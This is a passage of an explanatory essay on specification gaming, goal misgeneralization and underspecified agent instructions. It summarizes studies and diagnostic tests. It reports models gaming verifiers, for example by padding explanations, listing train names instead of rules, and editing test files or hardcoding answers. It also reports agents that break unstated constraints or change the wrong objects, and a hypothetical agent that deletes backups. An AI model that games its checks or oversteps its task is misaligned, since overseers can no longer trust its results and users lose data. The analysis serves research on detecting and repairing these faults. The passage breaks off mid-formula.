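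A set of features is sufficient if it determines the decision whatever values the other features take. A good explanation names a sufficient set that would stop being sufficient if any feature were removed. The researchers trained copies of one model with various flawed checks, and measured the quality of the explanations with an exact score that they did not use in training.

The loosest check tested only whether the explanation named the right decision, not whether its reasons were right. Training with this check barely changed the exact score, which went from 0.731 to 0.714. Nearly every explanation already named the right decision and earned full marks, so the model had nothing to learn from in 137 of the 150 training steps. This doesn't make the check safe, since in one repeat of the experiment the model ended 0.094 below a model trained on the exact score. The gap came from undirected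 drift, because the model had no higher reward to gain.

A stricter check required the named features to be sufficient but did not penalise unnecessary ones. Training did lead to gaming here. The models learned to pad their explanations, and one cited eight features when three settled the decision. In one run, the check's score ended at 0.940 while the exact score fell from 0.731 to 0.667.

Training therefore did not exploit the check that left out more. An omission leads to gaming only if the model can raise its reward by exploiting it, and the reward for an explanation that already gets the maximum score cannot go higher.

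An incomplete specification is therefore not always gamed, and gaming can occur even when the formal specification is complete. Gaming always requires a gap between the stated criterion and the intended requirement, but the gap may be in the training task or in the model's access to the verifier, as it was in the case where the formula was complete.

### What the repairs cost

Tan's filter discarded half the problems, and the ones that remained were harder to learn from. The training method compares eight answers to the same problem and learns only from differences in their rewards. If we ignore partial credit and each answer verifies with probability p, the chance of any difference is

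$$1-p^{8}-(1-p)^{8}.$$

This is more than 99 percent for p = 0.5, but only about 8 percent for p = 0.01. The filter removed many problems that the model could pass easily and left many that it almost never passed. Tan concludes that filtering made the reward more valid but weakened the learning signal.

Sometimes the missing property can be added to the check without changing the problems. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) gave models descriptions of eastbound and westbound trains and asked for a rule that explains the direction. A good answer might be that a train goes east if it has a red car. The original check tested only whether the answer put each train in the right group, so a model could pass by listing the eastbound trains by name. GPT-5 Nano did something like this in 368 of 1,000 problems, and the larger GPT-5 did so in four.

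The repaired check renames the trains and tests the same answer again. A genuine rule still works after the renaming, but a list of the old names does not. Helff and colleagues trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter model that differed only in which check supplied the reward. With the original check, the scores on the two checks diverged after about 250 training steps, and by step 500 the gap was about 3.5 points out of 10. With the renaming check, the gap stayed near zero.

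The extra check takes little compute because the model doesn't have to answer again, but somebody has to know of a change that should make no difference. Renaming the trains was an obvious candidate here, but it would not expose the empty list in LC0033.

Arunkumar and colleagues recommend penalising irrelevant features to stop padding, and auditing a check before using it to train a model. To audit a check, they run it on pairs of explanations of known quality and count how often it scores the worse one higher. The check that encouraged padding made this error on 21 percent of pairs. The check that ignored reasons made it on 50 percent, no better than a coin toss, so the error rate alone doesn't predict gaming. It also matters whether the check tends to score explanations too high, and how often its scores differ enough to train on.

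The audit needs no training run, but it needs the exact score, which most tasks lack. It also predicted the kind of failure better than the size of the failure. The loss from padding was 0.218 points in the original experiments and between 0.017 and 0.096 in ten repeats with other software and models.

Developers can also look for faulty tasks before an agent starts work. *SpecGuard* (Biyani and Dvijotham, 2026) searches for tests that contradict a task's description, the flaw that ImpossibleBench creates on purpose. A language model writes a formal specification in Lean from the description and the existing code, without seeing the tests. The same model separately translates the tests into Lean and then connects the two translations. If both translations are faithful and Lean can prove that any program that follows the specification must fail a test, the task is contradictory.

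On real software tasks with deliberately corrupted tests, the best model at detecting contradictions found 72.8 percent of them, and the best at proving them proved 51.1 percent. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the method cost $0.26 per task, wrongly flagged 6 percent of sound tasks and reached no verdict on about 35 percent of the corrupted ones. Holding back the tasks without a verdict as well as the flagged ones would stop about 92 percent of the contradictory tasks, but also about 24 percent of the sound ones.

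Lean's proof does not cover the translations. Biyani and Dvijotham checked 60 of the proved cases by hand and judged the translations faithful in 52. They tried the method on 22 real conflicts from GitHub, where it flagged nine and proved eight of those.

A search for contradictions between tests and a description looks for cases where no program can satisfy both. It would miss the flaw in LC0033, because the formula accepts 64 answers, including the right one. *DafnyCert* searches for another program that also verifies, which is better suited to gaps like this. Neither method would flag Farm-area, because its specification is consistent and permits only the right output. Tan found the exploit in Farm-area by reading the model's programs.

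## What "underspecified" means when it is said of an agent

Specification gaming happens only when the score favours the wrong behaviour. But an agent can also learn the wrong thing from a reward that was correct throughout training, and some researchers call that case underspecified. Others use the word for a user's instruction that leaves out something the agent needs to know. These are different problems, and neither is quite the ML underspecification that D'Amour and colleagues describe.

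### A coin that never moved

CoinRun is a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and tries to reach a coin. For *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents to play it with a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and 0 for everything else. The game generates new levels automatically, so the agents could not succeed by memorising a route, but the coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall.

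The researchers then tested the agents on levels with the coin in a random place. The agents still got past the enemies and obstacles, but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, because the agents kept their skills in the new situation and used them to pursue the wrong goal. If the agents had died or got stuck, that would have been a capability failure.

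The agents could have learned either "run to the right" or "go to the wall", since both explain the same behaviour. To tell the two apart, the researchers built levels with an end wall that the character could pass through. In all 114 cases where an agent reached the wall, it kept going right. Yet the part of the agent that estimates future reward gave its highest values to positions just before the wall. The same agent had therefore learned two different substitutes for the coin in one training run.

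*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) extends the idea to any system that learns. By its definition, a model misgeneralizes its goal if it could do the intended task in the new situation, perhaps after a little tuning, but its behaviour there fits some other goal. The model doesn't have to represent a goal internally or want anything. The training feedback must have been correct, and the problem arises because that feedback was "underspecified".

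They illustrate this with an assistant that learns a user's taste in flights from two of her choices. The assistant assumes that Alice scores each flight by

$$a\cdot\text{cost}+b\cdot\text{stops}+c\cdot\text{night},$$

where "night" is 1 for a night flight and 0 otherwise, and it looks for weights that predict what she chose. Both times, Alice took the only non-stop flight, which happened to be at night. Her real weights are −1, −5 and −3, so she dislikes all three features. In the first choice, the non-stop flight cost 7 and scores −10, while the alternatives score −12 and −13. But the weights 1, −5 and 2 predict the same choice, with scores of 9, 1 and 3, and they describe someone who enjoys high prices and night flights. They predict the second choice too.

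Now suppose an airline offers Alice two non-stop flights, a day flight for 3 and a night flight for 9. The day flight scores −3 and the night flight −12 under her real weights, but they score 3 and 11 under the other weights. An assistant that has learned the other weights will book the expensive night flight, even though all the feedback it received was accurate.

The flights have the same structure as the two inputs that always agree. But while D'Amour and colleagues' models varied with the random seed, Langosco and colleagues' CoinRun agents behaved the same way across seeds. Comparing ten seeds of the CoinRun agent might therefore not have revealed the problem. The training levels didn't favour the end of the level over the coin, so something in the network or the learning algorithm did, perhaps because a direction is easier to learn than an object. The pipeline counts as underspecified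 only if we treat the choice of network and learning algorithm as open, as with the weight penalty that made every run fail alike.

Most known examples are small, and Shah and colleagues acknowledge that they designed many of theirs to show the effect. One exception is an agent trained to visit coloured spheres in the right order, sometimes alongside a partner that knew the order. When Shah and colleagues paired it with a partner that visited them in the wrong order, the agent kept following that partner, even though it could observe that it was losing points. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) found little evidence that goal misgeneralization was then a major cause of misalignment in general-purpose AI.

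### One word on both sides of the line

Two documents from 2025 apply "underspecified" to opposite failures. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's safety plan, traces misalignment to a specification that is "either incorrect (SG) or underspecified (GMG)". SG stands for specification gaming and GMG for goal misgeneralization.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, instead describes goal *misspecification* as "often due to under-specification". Goal misspecification means that the training objective fails to capture what people want, which makes specification gaming possible. The paper attributes goal misgeneralization to training on a limited amount of data.

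Both documents use CoinRun as an example of goal misgeneralization with a correct reward, but they apply "underspecified" to different things. Bengio and colleagues illustrate misspecification with King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and forgot about his food and his daughter. His wish was underspecified like an incomplete formula, because it lacked a condition he cared about. In the DeepMind plan, the training data are underspecified because they fit more than one goal. Either usage is clear if the writer names what is underspecified, as in "underspecified objective" or "underspecified training data".

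The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains both failures without using the word "underspecified". It says misspecification means that the goal a system receives is an imperfect proxy for the intended one, and misgeneralisation means that the system draws the wrong general lesson from its training data. It adds that the imperfect goal can come from a developer or a user, which would make a careless instruction misspecification too.

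### Two versions of CoinRun

A hypothetical second team also wants an agent that collects coins. Detecting the end of a level is easier to program than detecting a coin, so this team gives the reward of 10 for reaching the end. Nobody has run this experiment, but its outcome is easy to work out. As long as the coin is at the end, both reward functions give the same reward for every episode, so the teams will get identical agents if they use the same code and random seed.

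| Level | What the agent does | Reward for the coin | Reward for the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin at the end (training) | Runs to the end | 10 | 10 |
| Coin in the middle | Runs past the coin to the end | 0 | 10 |
| Coin in the middle | Takes the coin and stops | 10 | 0 |

When somebody moves the coin, both agents run past it. The first team's reward function would give that episode 0, so the agent has misgeneralized. The second team's would give it 10, so the reward was wrong. Langosco and colleagues make the same distinction, saying that unintended behaviour scores highly under a misspecified reward and poorly in goal misgeneralization.

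The DeepMind plan argues that one can assess misalignment by examining the model alone. This may reveal that an agent is heading for the end of the level rather than the coin, but not which team built the agent, because the difference is in a reward function that is no longer running.

This difference matters when training resumes. Langosco and colleagues found that the agents became far better at pursuing the coin when 2 percent of the training levels had it in a random place. The first team can therefore correct its agent by adding a few such levels. Moving the coin in every level would not correct the second team's agent, because it would still be rewarded for running past the coin.

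The second agent has gamed its reward by Krakovna and colleagues' definition, but not by Krentsel and colleagues' stricter one, because heading for the end of the level earned the same reward as heading for the coin during the original training. Heading for the end would earn more if the second team trained on levels with the coin in the middle, where an agent that stops at the coin earns nothing.

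InstructGPT is a real borderline case. OpenAI trained it on human preferences and wanted it to be helpful, truthful and harmless, but it gave detailed advice on how to steal from a grocery store. Shah and colleagues suggest that its training included few harmful questions, so the goal "give an informative answer" fitted the feedback as well as the intended goal did. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) repeats this conjecture. But OpenAI had told the people who rated answers during training to put helpfulness first. If those raters would have preferred the shoplifting advice to a refusal, the feedback was at fault, and *AI Alignment* (2023), a survey of the field, notes that this would be specification gaming.

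One of InstructGPT's developers guessed that the raters had disagreed about such answers. If so, there is no single original scorer to consult, and Shah and colleagues do not settle the case.

### Is the reward simply incomplete?

A critic could reject the distinction and argue that goal misgeneralization is just misspecification, because a reward that gives no guidance about new situations is incomplete. The CoinRun researchers wanted an agent that finds coins anywhere, but they trained it only on levels with the coin at the end. On this view, they left out part of their requirement.

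This description of CoinRun confuses the reward function with the rewards the agent received. The function is a rule in the game's code that applies to every level, including those with the coin in the middle, and a designer would have nothing to add to it. An incomplete formula accepts some unacceptable behaviour, whereas this function gives such behaviour a reward of 0. The agent lacked experience of levels in which the rule would have made a difference.

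The critic could answer that the training levels are also part of the specification, and Kenton and colleagues use the word that broadly. On this view, the flaw was in the choice of levels. This is consistent, and it points to the levels that need changing. But it also makes almost any failure on unfamiliar data a misspecification, so a developer who hears the word no longer knows whether to inspect the reward or the data.

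The objection is much stronger when the reward is undefined for the new case. In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then put it in mazes with a red line and a yellow gem. It went for the gem 89 percent of the time. They call this goal misgeneralization only if the agent "is meant to collect lines and not gems". A reward for yellow lines doesn't determine which of the two objects the agent should prefer, so somebody has to extend the requirement before anyone can say that the agent got it wrong. Feedback from human raters often has this gap, because it covers only the answers they have seen.

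Bengio and colleagues argue that a foolproof account of what is unacceptable might have to list exponentially many behaviours, which is not feasible. If they are right, every reward for an open-ended task is incomplete somewhere. Saying that the reward was incomplete would then explain few failures, because it would be true of nearly all of them. It is more useful to ask whether the reward covered the episode that went wrong.

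### Instructions with something missing

Task underspecification concerns what a user asks of an agent after training. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (She, Liang and Kang, 2026) calls a request underspecified when the request and the available context together cannot determine the intended sequence of actions. It distinguishes this from ambiguity, which is a property of language. For example, "Delete the old branch" is underspecified in a project with three old branches, but not in a project with one.

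*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured what happens when different kinds of information are missing from a task. Each of its 48 computer tasks has seven versions. One is complete, and the others blur or omit the goal, the context (such as which file to use) or the constraints on what the agent may do. Five models attempted every version in four harnesses (the software that carries out a model's actions and manages its input), with 20,160 runs in total.

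With complete instructions, the agents finished 77.0 percent of the tasks and respected the constraints in 98.7 percent of runs. Making the goal vague or omitting it lowered completion by 57.2 points on average. Doing the same to the constraints lowered completion by only 2.1 points but lowered compliance with them by 73.0 points.

| What the instruction lacked | Completed | Complied | Both | Asked a question |
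|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, blurred | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% | 13.2% |
| Goal, omitted | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 31.8% |
| Context, blurred | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% | 11.7% |
| Context, omitted | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 15.6% |
| Constraints, blurred | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% | 5.8% |
| Constraints, omitted | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 4.9% |

Agents finished slightly more often when constraints were omitted than when instructions were complete, but every run they finished without the full instructions broke a constraint. A benchmark that checked only whether agents finished would have missed this effect.

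Nobody answered the agents' questions, so a run counted as unfinished if the agent sensibly stopped to ask about a missing goal. This accounts for only part of the 57.2-point drop. In one subset of 141 runs with the goal omitted, 112 ended unfinished without breaking a constraint, and in 57 of those the agent had asked nothing.

The figure for constraints may exaggerate how often agents overstep when a user merely forgets a rule. In one published example, the complete request asks an agent to schedule a meeting and forbids it to open protected profiles and validation files. The other version omits this rule and also tells the agent to "use any readiness or validation material that appears useful". An agent that does so is following its instructions, but the evaluation still applies the omitted rule.

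### How often agents ask

Agents differ widely in how readily they ask clarifying questions. *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) removed information from tasks in three existing benchmarks and gave agents a tool for questioning a simulated user. GPT-5.2 asked questions in 97 percent of runs on a benchmark of software tool use, while Gemini 3 Flash never asked any on a benchmark of repairs to large programs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 73 percent of the tool-use runs but only 11 percent of the repair runs. Newer models have since replaced all of these.

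Agents recovered much of the loss when they could ask for the missing information. With full information, Claude Opus 4.5 had solved every tool-use task in at least one of three attempts. It solved 47 percent when information was missing and 78 percent when it could ask for it.

The number of questions also depended on how the prompt described the user. Across 300 runs, Sonnet 4.5 asked 266 questions when told that the user was sitting beside it and waiting to help, and 124 when told that the user was busy and should be interrupted only to avoid a factual failure. Its questions raised the average score for partial progress by 25.6 points with the available user and 16.7 with the busy one, so the extra questions were useful.

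In *LHAW*, the agents had an obvious way to ask. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines how agents behave when they can simply act. Its benchmark, UnderSpecBench, covers 69 routine jobs in running software, such as deleting stale branches or rolling back a release. Each job has 32 instructions that vary in how clearly they state the action, how precisely they identify the target and how much damage a mistake could do. The environment and the correct action are the same for all 32.

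The five combinations of model and harness asked a question in 1.7 to 44.5 percent of runs. The agent changed the wrong object or did more than the job required in 27.0 to 46.3 percent of all runs, and in 55.8 to 67.8 percent of the runs in which it acted at all.

Vagueness about the target reduced safety the most. When the instruction identified one object exactly, 67.9 percent of the agents' actions were safe, compared with 8.6 percent for the vaguest descriptions. The potential for damage hardly affected whether agents acted. They acted in 65.5 percent of low-stakes runs and 64.0 percent of high-stakes ones. Agents asked more questions as the target became less certain, but not consistently more as the intended action became less clear. Ji and colleagues attribute this difference to agents having an obvious question to ask when they find three candidate branches, but nothing definite to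 ask about when the intended action is vague.

*AM-Bench* only partly fits this explanation, because its agents asked the most questions when the goal was missing altogether and fewer than half as many when it was blurred. Pu and colleagues similarly observed that a vague phrase such as "the file" often led agents to make a confident wrong assumption, while a complete omission may be easier to notice. Huang and colleagues estimated that if agents had received the complete instruction each time they asked a question, success with an omitted goal would have risen from 12.5 to 36.6 percent, overtaking success with a blurred goal, at 31.6 percent.

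The harness can matter as much as the model. Codex-5.1-mini asked in 31.8 percent of UnderSpecBench runs in Codex, OpenAI's own harness, and in 10.5 percent in OpenCode, where it more often stopped after a plan or a trial run. Ji and colleagues suspect this is because Codex offers an explicit way to ask, but they did not test this. The harness's effect also varies by model. In *AM-Bench*, DeepSeek-V4 Pro asked in 47.3 percent of underspecified runs in the NullClaw harness and 3.0 percent in OpenClaw. GPT-5.6 Sol asked less often in NullClaw (10.5 percent) than in OpenClaw (19.4 percent).

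### Closer to a formula than to a training pipeline

Task underspecification resembles an incomplete formal specification more than it resembles ML underspecification. Let A be the set of actions that fit an instruction in its context, and G the set that the user would accept. Both sets contain behaviours, as the set that satisfies a formula does, and A includes actions outside G because somebody left out a condition. Adding a sentence to the instruction can fix this without retraining. The *AM-Bench* agents that finished their tasks while breaking an unstated constraint failed in much the same way as the clean-up routine that satisfied its formula and deleted the backups. In ML underspecification, the set contains trained models, and there is no reason for training to return one rather than another.

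The best evidence for the opposite view is how erratic agents are. In the Codex harness, the agents in *AM-Bench* succeeded at least once in three attempts on 36.1 percent of the underspecified tasks, but all three times on only 9.7 percent. This resembles the arbitrary choice among equal candidates that D'Amour and colleagues describe, except that the model was the same in all three attempts. Only its way of filling the gap varied, and a loose formula leaves a programmer the same freedom.

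ML underspecification can still contribute indirectly, by leaving open whether training produces a model that asks or one that guesses when instructions are incomplete. A score on complete instructions gives little information about this. The two GPT-5.6 models had the highest success rates in *AM-Bench* with complete instructions and the lowest, on average, with incomplete ones. They come from a different pipeline than the models they were compared with, so this doesn't prove that one pipeline could have produced both kinds of model, but it does show that a test on complete instructions can rank models in the wrong order for a user who writes incomplete ones.

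Instructions, like formal specifications, can be deliberately loose. The definition in She et al. requires the request and context to determine a single sequence of actions, which is too strict if taken literally, because a user who wants ten log files deleted rarely cares which goes first. Pu et al. sort omissions by their effect. Of their 285 incomplete tasks, the agents always failed on 121, got mixed results on 94 and reliably worked out the missing information on 70. This is practical, but the classification depends on which agents were tested, whereas the incompleteness of a formula doesn't depend on the program. A more knowledgeable agent might reliably work out what is missing from a task that these agents always failed.

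The comparison with formulas does not hold when an agent can ask the user what a request means. A verifier has to judge a program against the formula as it stands, but the user, as Lahiri pointed out, is the only authority on what the specification should have been. She et al. therefore hold agents to a stricter standard than a verifier could. In their example, a user asks an agent to "handle" some payment requests, and the agent pays them. A check against the words alone would pass this, since paying is one way to handle a request. She et al. count it as misaligned because the agent acted on one of several plausible readings without asking.

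If an agent could have asked but guessed instead, the omission in the instruction only partly explains the failure. The agent's readiness to act without asking also contributed, and that depends on its training, its harness and even a line in the prompt about how busy the user is. But an agent that asked about every gap would be useless for long tasks. Pu and colleagues judged that GPT-5.2 asked for unnecessary clarification in 38 percent of the runs in which it asked anything.

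An agent also has to notice that something is missing before it can ask. A missing goal is easy to notice because the agent doesn't know what to produce, but nothing in the instruction shows that a constraint is missing, just as a coverage tool can't detect that a formula lacks a condition about backups. This is probably one reason why agents asked in 31.8 percent of runs without a goal but in only 4.9 percent of runs without constraints. An agent told to free up disk space has a clear goal and an obvious next step. To stop and ask about the backup archive, it would have to use general knowledge of what backups are for, which a language model has but a verifier doesn't.

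## Tests that tell the three apart, and the repair each calls for

When an AI agent deletes a backup archive, the deletion looks the same whether it resulted from a random seed, a gap in the formal specification or a badly chosen reward. To find the cause, engineers can retrain the model with a different seed, check the deletion against every written property, and check how the original reward scores it.

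### Train the model again

The first test applies the method of D'Amour and colleagues to a single failure, and works for any learned component. Engineers rerun the pipeline with different random seeds, keep the models that score about equally well, and test each one in the situation where the original failed. If some fail and others don't, the pipeline is underspecified for that behaviour.

If they all fail, the training data may be at fault. For example, one skin-lesion classifier relied on the ink marks surgeons leave around lesions that doctors consider cancerous. A model needs the ink to get the best possible score on such photographs, so retraining with a new seed would not fix the problem.

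Sampling many answers from one model does not show what another training run would produce. If an agent deletes the archive in three of ten attempts, all ten attempts come from the same weights. *Why2Speak* (2026) repeated training three times for each of two rewards. Every run showed a statistically significant effect compared with its own controls, but for one reward the effects were 0.046, −0.070 and 0.110. More samples from any one of these models would have given a more precise estimate for that model without showing that another run could reverse the sign. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) warns that error bars based on pooled samples can understate the variation between runs, and repeats its comparisons with each run as a single data point.

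A few runs may not be enough to show that a failure varies between runs. If nine in ten training runs produce a harmful model, the chance that five new runs all do so is 0.9⁵, or 59 percent. The failure can also appear in every run because all the runs share a habitual design choice, like the weight penalty that made all the two-input models wrong in the same way.

Engineers also have to vary the pretraining seed, because varying only the fine-tuning seed can miss much of the problem. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, studied reward models, which learn from human preferences to score a language model's answers. For each task and model size, they trained 25 reward models by combining five pretraining seeds with five fine-tuning seeds. The 25 models had nearly the same held-out accuracy, with a standard deviation of at most 1.2 points. But on two of the three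 tasks, when two models with different pretraining seeds each picked the best of 16 answers, they disagreed more than half the time. Models that shared a pretraining seed were more likely to make the same errors.

### Compare the failure with every written property

In the second test, engineers check a record of what the agent did against each formal property it was supposed to satisfy and each assumption about the environment. If they all hold and the behaviour is still unacceptable, a property is missing.

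If the behaviour violated a property, enforcement failed. Perhaps the agent acted through unverified code, or a tool reported success after crashing, as happened in one system that Fonseca and colleagues studied. Adding another property would not help, because the agent could violate it in the same way. If an assumption was false, the proof did not apply.

A property can also hold vacuously. "The agent never deletes a file marked as a backup" is true of the disk-space agent if nobody marked any files. The record can be misleading, for example if it lists each file's current owner instead of its owner when the agent deleted it. Someone also has to decide whether an omission was a mistake or deliberate, and IronFleet's developers and their critics could not agree on this.

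The larger problem is that this test comes out positive for most failures that surprise people. They satisfy every written property, because a property that covered them would have raised an alarm. A positive result explains why the formula did not stop the agent, but not why the agent went for the archive.

### Ask the original scorer

The third test checks whether the failure scores higher than an acceptable way of handling the same situation. Engineers score both with the reward function, test suite or human raters that scored the system in training. This comparison also distinguishes the two versions of CoinRun, whose agents behave identically.

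Engineers then change the scoring so that the failure no longer raises the score, continue training, and check whether the behaviour fades. They should also train a second copy of the model for the same amount of extra time under the old scoring, since any further training might change the behaviour.

*Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) applies a similar check to single answers. In one setting, the prompt for a math problem contains a hint that gives away the answer. If the hint is replaced with a wrong one, a model that was only copying it fails. The paper counts a response as hacking if it earns the reward only while the loophole exists.

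*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) presents an environment in which a program can compare the two scores exactly. A model receives some numbers and a target, and has to write an arithmetic expression that reaches the target. It can also edit the file that tests its answer. The training reward is 1 if the test passes. The true reward, which training never uses, is 1 if the expression solves the original problem. A model that gets a training reward of 1 and a true reward of 0 has hacked the reward.

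Few real tasks have an exact true reward, so engineers often use hidden tests instead. Khalifa and colleagues caution that a program can pass the visible tests and fail the hidden ones because of an ordinary bug, so this result alone doesn't prove gaming. They used a second language model to look for signs of deliberate shortcuts, such as answers copied from the visible tests.

Behaviour that depends on a reward can fade and come back. In *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026), attempts at hacking became less common while they went unrewarded and returned once a version of the exploit was rewarded. But behaviour can also continue after the reward that produced it is gone. Khalifa and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on their arithmetic task and then gave it ordinary programming problems, with no further training. Of its solutions that passed the visible tests, 41 percent cheated, compared with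 4 percent for the original model. The trained model had also switched from tampering with the test file to writing the expected answers into its code.

In *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), two models cheated on 52 and 13 percent of the problems in a separate programming benchmark after reinforcement learning that rewarded hacking, compared with 0.5 and 6.4 percent after reinforcement learning on ordinary programming. Hacking can also persist within a single session. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), models played a series of games, and once a model had hacked one, it almost always hacked again. If a behaviour fades when its reward disappears while the control copy keeps it, that is good evidence of gaming, but the reward may still have caused a behaviour that persists.

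### The disk-space agent, with invented numbers

Suppose the disk-space agent learned by reinforcement learning, with a reward for every gigabyte it deleted, and that a verified routine confirms that the agent's account owns each file before deleting it. All the numbers here are invented. The engineers trained the agent on copies of 1,000 servers, and on only one of them could it reach a backup archive. As before, deleting old logs earns 200 over 30 days, and deleting the archive every morning earns 1,500. A model that cleans up properly everywhere averages 200, and one that also exploits the archive averages

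$$\frac{999\times 200+1{,}500}{1{,}000}=201.3.$$

The difference is less than 1 percent, and the engineers ignore differences that small.

They retrain the agent with 20 new seeds, and all 20 models score between 200 and 201.3. On a copy of the server where the failure happened, 12 of them delete the archive. The other eight, which never happened to try deleting it during training, leave it alone.

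Next, the engineers check the record of the original failure. The agent deleted 412 files, its account owned all of them, and every assumption about the environment held. The formula has no condition about backups.

Finally, they compare scores on that server. The original reward function gives 1,500 for deleting the archive and 200 for deleting only logs. They train the 12 harmful models further with a reward for space still free at the end of the month, and 11 of them stop deleting the archive. Copies that get the same extra training with the old reward all keep deleting it. The twelfth model still deletes the archive under the new reward, probably because the behavior it learned under the old one persisted.

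All three answers are yes. The seed determined whether a run found the archive, the reward then reinforced deleting it, and the formula allowed the deletion. A company that stopped after the first positive test would have missed the other two faults.

Other combinations point to a narrower repair:

| Does the failure vary between equally scoring models? | Did every written property hold? | Does the score favour the failure? | Most likely fault | First repair |
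|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes, or there were none | No | ML underspecification | Add a stress test, or training data that separates the possible solutions |
| No | Yes, or there were none | No | Training data or a design choice that misleads every run, as in goal misgeneralization | Add the missing situations to the training data |
| Nothing was learned | Yes | There was no score | Incomplete formal specification | Add the missing property |
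| No | Yes, or there were none | Yes | Specification gaming | Change the reward or the tests |
| Either | No | Either | Failed enforcement | Find out how the behaviour got past the check |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | All three | Change the reward first, then add the property and the stress test |

### Repairs applied to the wrong fault

The original file-sorter could judge files by location or by whether other programs depend on them. To repair it, engineers can use a stress test with needed files in temporary directories to choose among models that score equally well, or they can add such files to the training data.

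Choosing among models does much less against specification gaming. If every model with a high reward exploits the reward, none of them is a good choice. A company that trains several models and keeps the highest scorer will make the problem worse. Among the 20 disk-space agents, those that delete archives score 201.3 on average and the others score 200, so choosing the top scorer selects an agent that deletes backups.

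Averaging several models has a similar limit. Suppose each of n reward models overrates a bad answer by an amount b that they all share, plus an error eᵢ of its own. The error of their average is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(b+e_i)=b+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}e_i.$$

If the individual errors are independent and average zero, the last term shrinks as n grows, but b stays the same. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that averaging mitigates reward hacking when each reward model is unbiased, and notes that averaging cannot remove mistakes the models share.

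Eisenstein and colleagues found both effects. Groups of five reward models gave better results than single ones, especially when their pretraining seeds differed. But language models trained against these groups exploited weaknesses that all five members shared. Summaries became too short when rewarded for factual accuracy and too long when rewarded for quality. Similarly, 20 verified clean-up routines could vote on every deletion without any of their proofs covering backups.

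Adding a property repairs an incomplete formula, but adding a rule against one exploit leaves a faulty reward in place. If the engineers prohibit the disk-space agent from deleting backups, it will still earn more reward by deleting other large files that a program recreates overnight.

In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of repair in simulations of rule systems such as drug-patent law and airline ticketing. They trained a language model to score well under the rules. Each time it found a loophole, another model wrote a rule that closed it, and strategies that broke the new rule earned nothing. They repeated this for 100 rounds in five of the simulations. Scores peaked early, but the model kept finding new loopholes, and many later strategies used the same mechanism as earlier ones, reworded to comply with the new rules. Raising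 the scoring penalties up to 20-fold delayed the first loophole, but the model still found most of the loopholes that real regulators had later closed.

This experiment encouraged the search by giving extra reward to strategies that complied with the rules and beat the previous best score. It also used a language model to simulate the institutions. Liu and colleagues present the results as evidence for a mechanism, not as a measure of real damage.

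Adding penalties worked much better for Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*. They trained models for clinical counselling and creative writing. A language model periodically read the answers, looked for recurring faults that the reward seemed to encourage, and wrote penalties for them. A judge then applied these penalties to every answer. When the models were trained on the reward alone, scores kept rising but results on outside benchmarks eventually fell. Adding the penalties improved results and allowed training to continue for longer. Baldo and colleagues kept correcting the score itself, and their penalties targeted faults that had spread through many answers, which may be easier to describe than the next loophole in a patent law.

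Penalizing detected hacks can also help. Khalifa and colleagues subtracted up to 0.75 from the reward when a model hacked their arithmetic task. A detected hack still earned 0.25, more than the 0 for an honest failure, but the penalty brought hacking below 20 percent while the models kept improving at the real task. Every hack in their environment required a forbidden edit to a file, so comparing files caught them all. Instructions that prohibited tampering also suppressed hacking, but the stricter version reduced correct solutions to zero. The best result came from removing the examples of hacking, about 1.2 percent of the total, from the data used to train the models before reinforcement learning. That repair addressed the source of the hacking but left the test file as vulnerable as before.

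Engineers can also correct the reward function directly. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a way to do this using preferences between examples of behaviour. Under the method's assumptions, once further corrections stop changing the resulting policy, that policy performs at least as well as a reference policy chosen beforehand, so the guarantee is weak if the reference policy is poor.

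Changing the score does not fix faults that the score did not cause. The first CoinRun team already had the right reward function and needed different levels. A programmer wrote the clean-up routine by hand and was not rewarded for deleting backups, so there is no incentive to remove. A new loss function that still only compares predictions with labels would not help the file-sorter, because both kinds of model make the same predictions on the existing data and would get the same loss.

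Adding a test score can create a new fault. Roth, Luz de Araujo and colleagues (2024), in *Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence*, use "specification overfitting" for cases where a system improves on an added measure, such as a fairness metric, at the expense of its main task or other requirements. They reviewed 74 papers that measured an additional property. In 62, the researchers also tried to improve that measure, but only 48 examined what this did to other measures, and 59 gave no advice on how developers should use the results. A stress test that engineers keep out of training can reveal differences between models. If they train on it, it becomes part of the reward, and they need another test to check whether the models have learned to game it.

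### Are all three the same problem?

In almost every row of the table, people relied on a check that differed from what they wanted. The distinctions can seem unnecessary because one could call each of these cases a proxy that differs from intent and tell engineers to improve the proxy.

That description is accurate, but it applies to many systems that work well. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, a failure-mode analysis, write that "incompleteness alone does not establish an unsafe specification". They compare a specified score G_S with the human evaluation G_H of the same policies. If

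$$G_S(\pi)=a\,G_H(\pi)+b,\qquad a>0,$$

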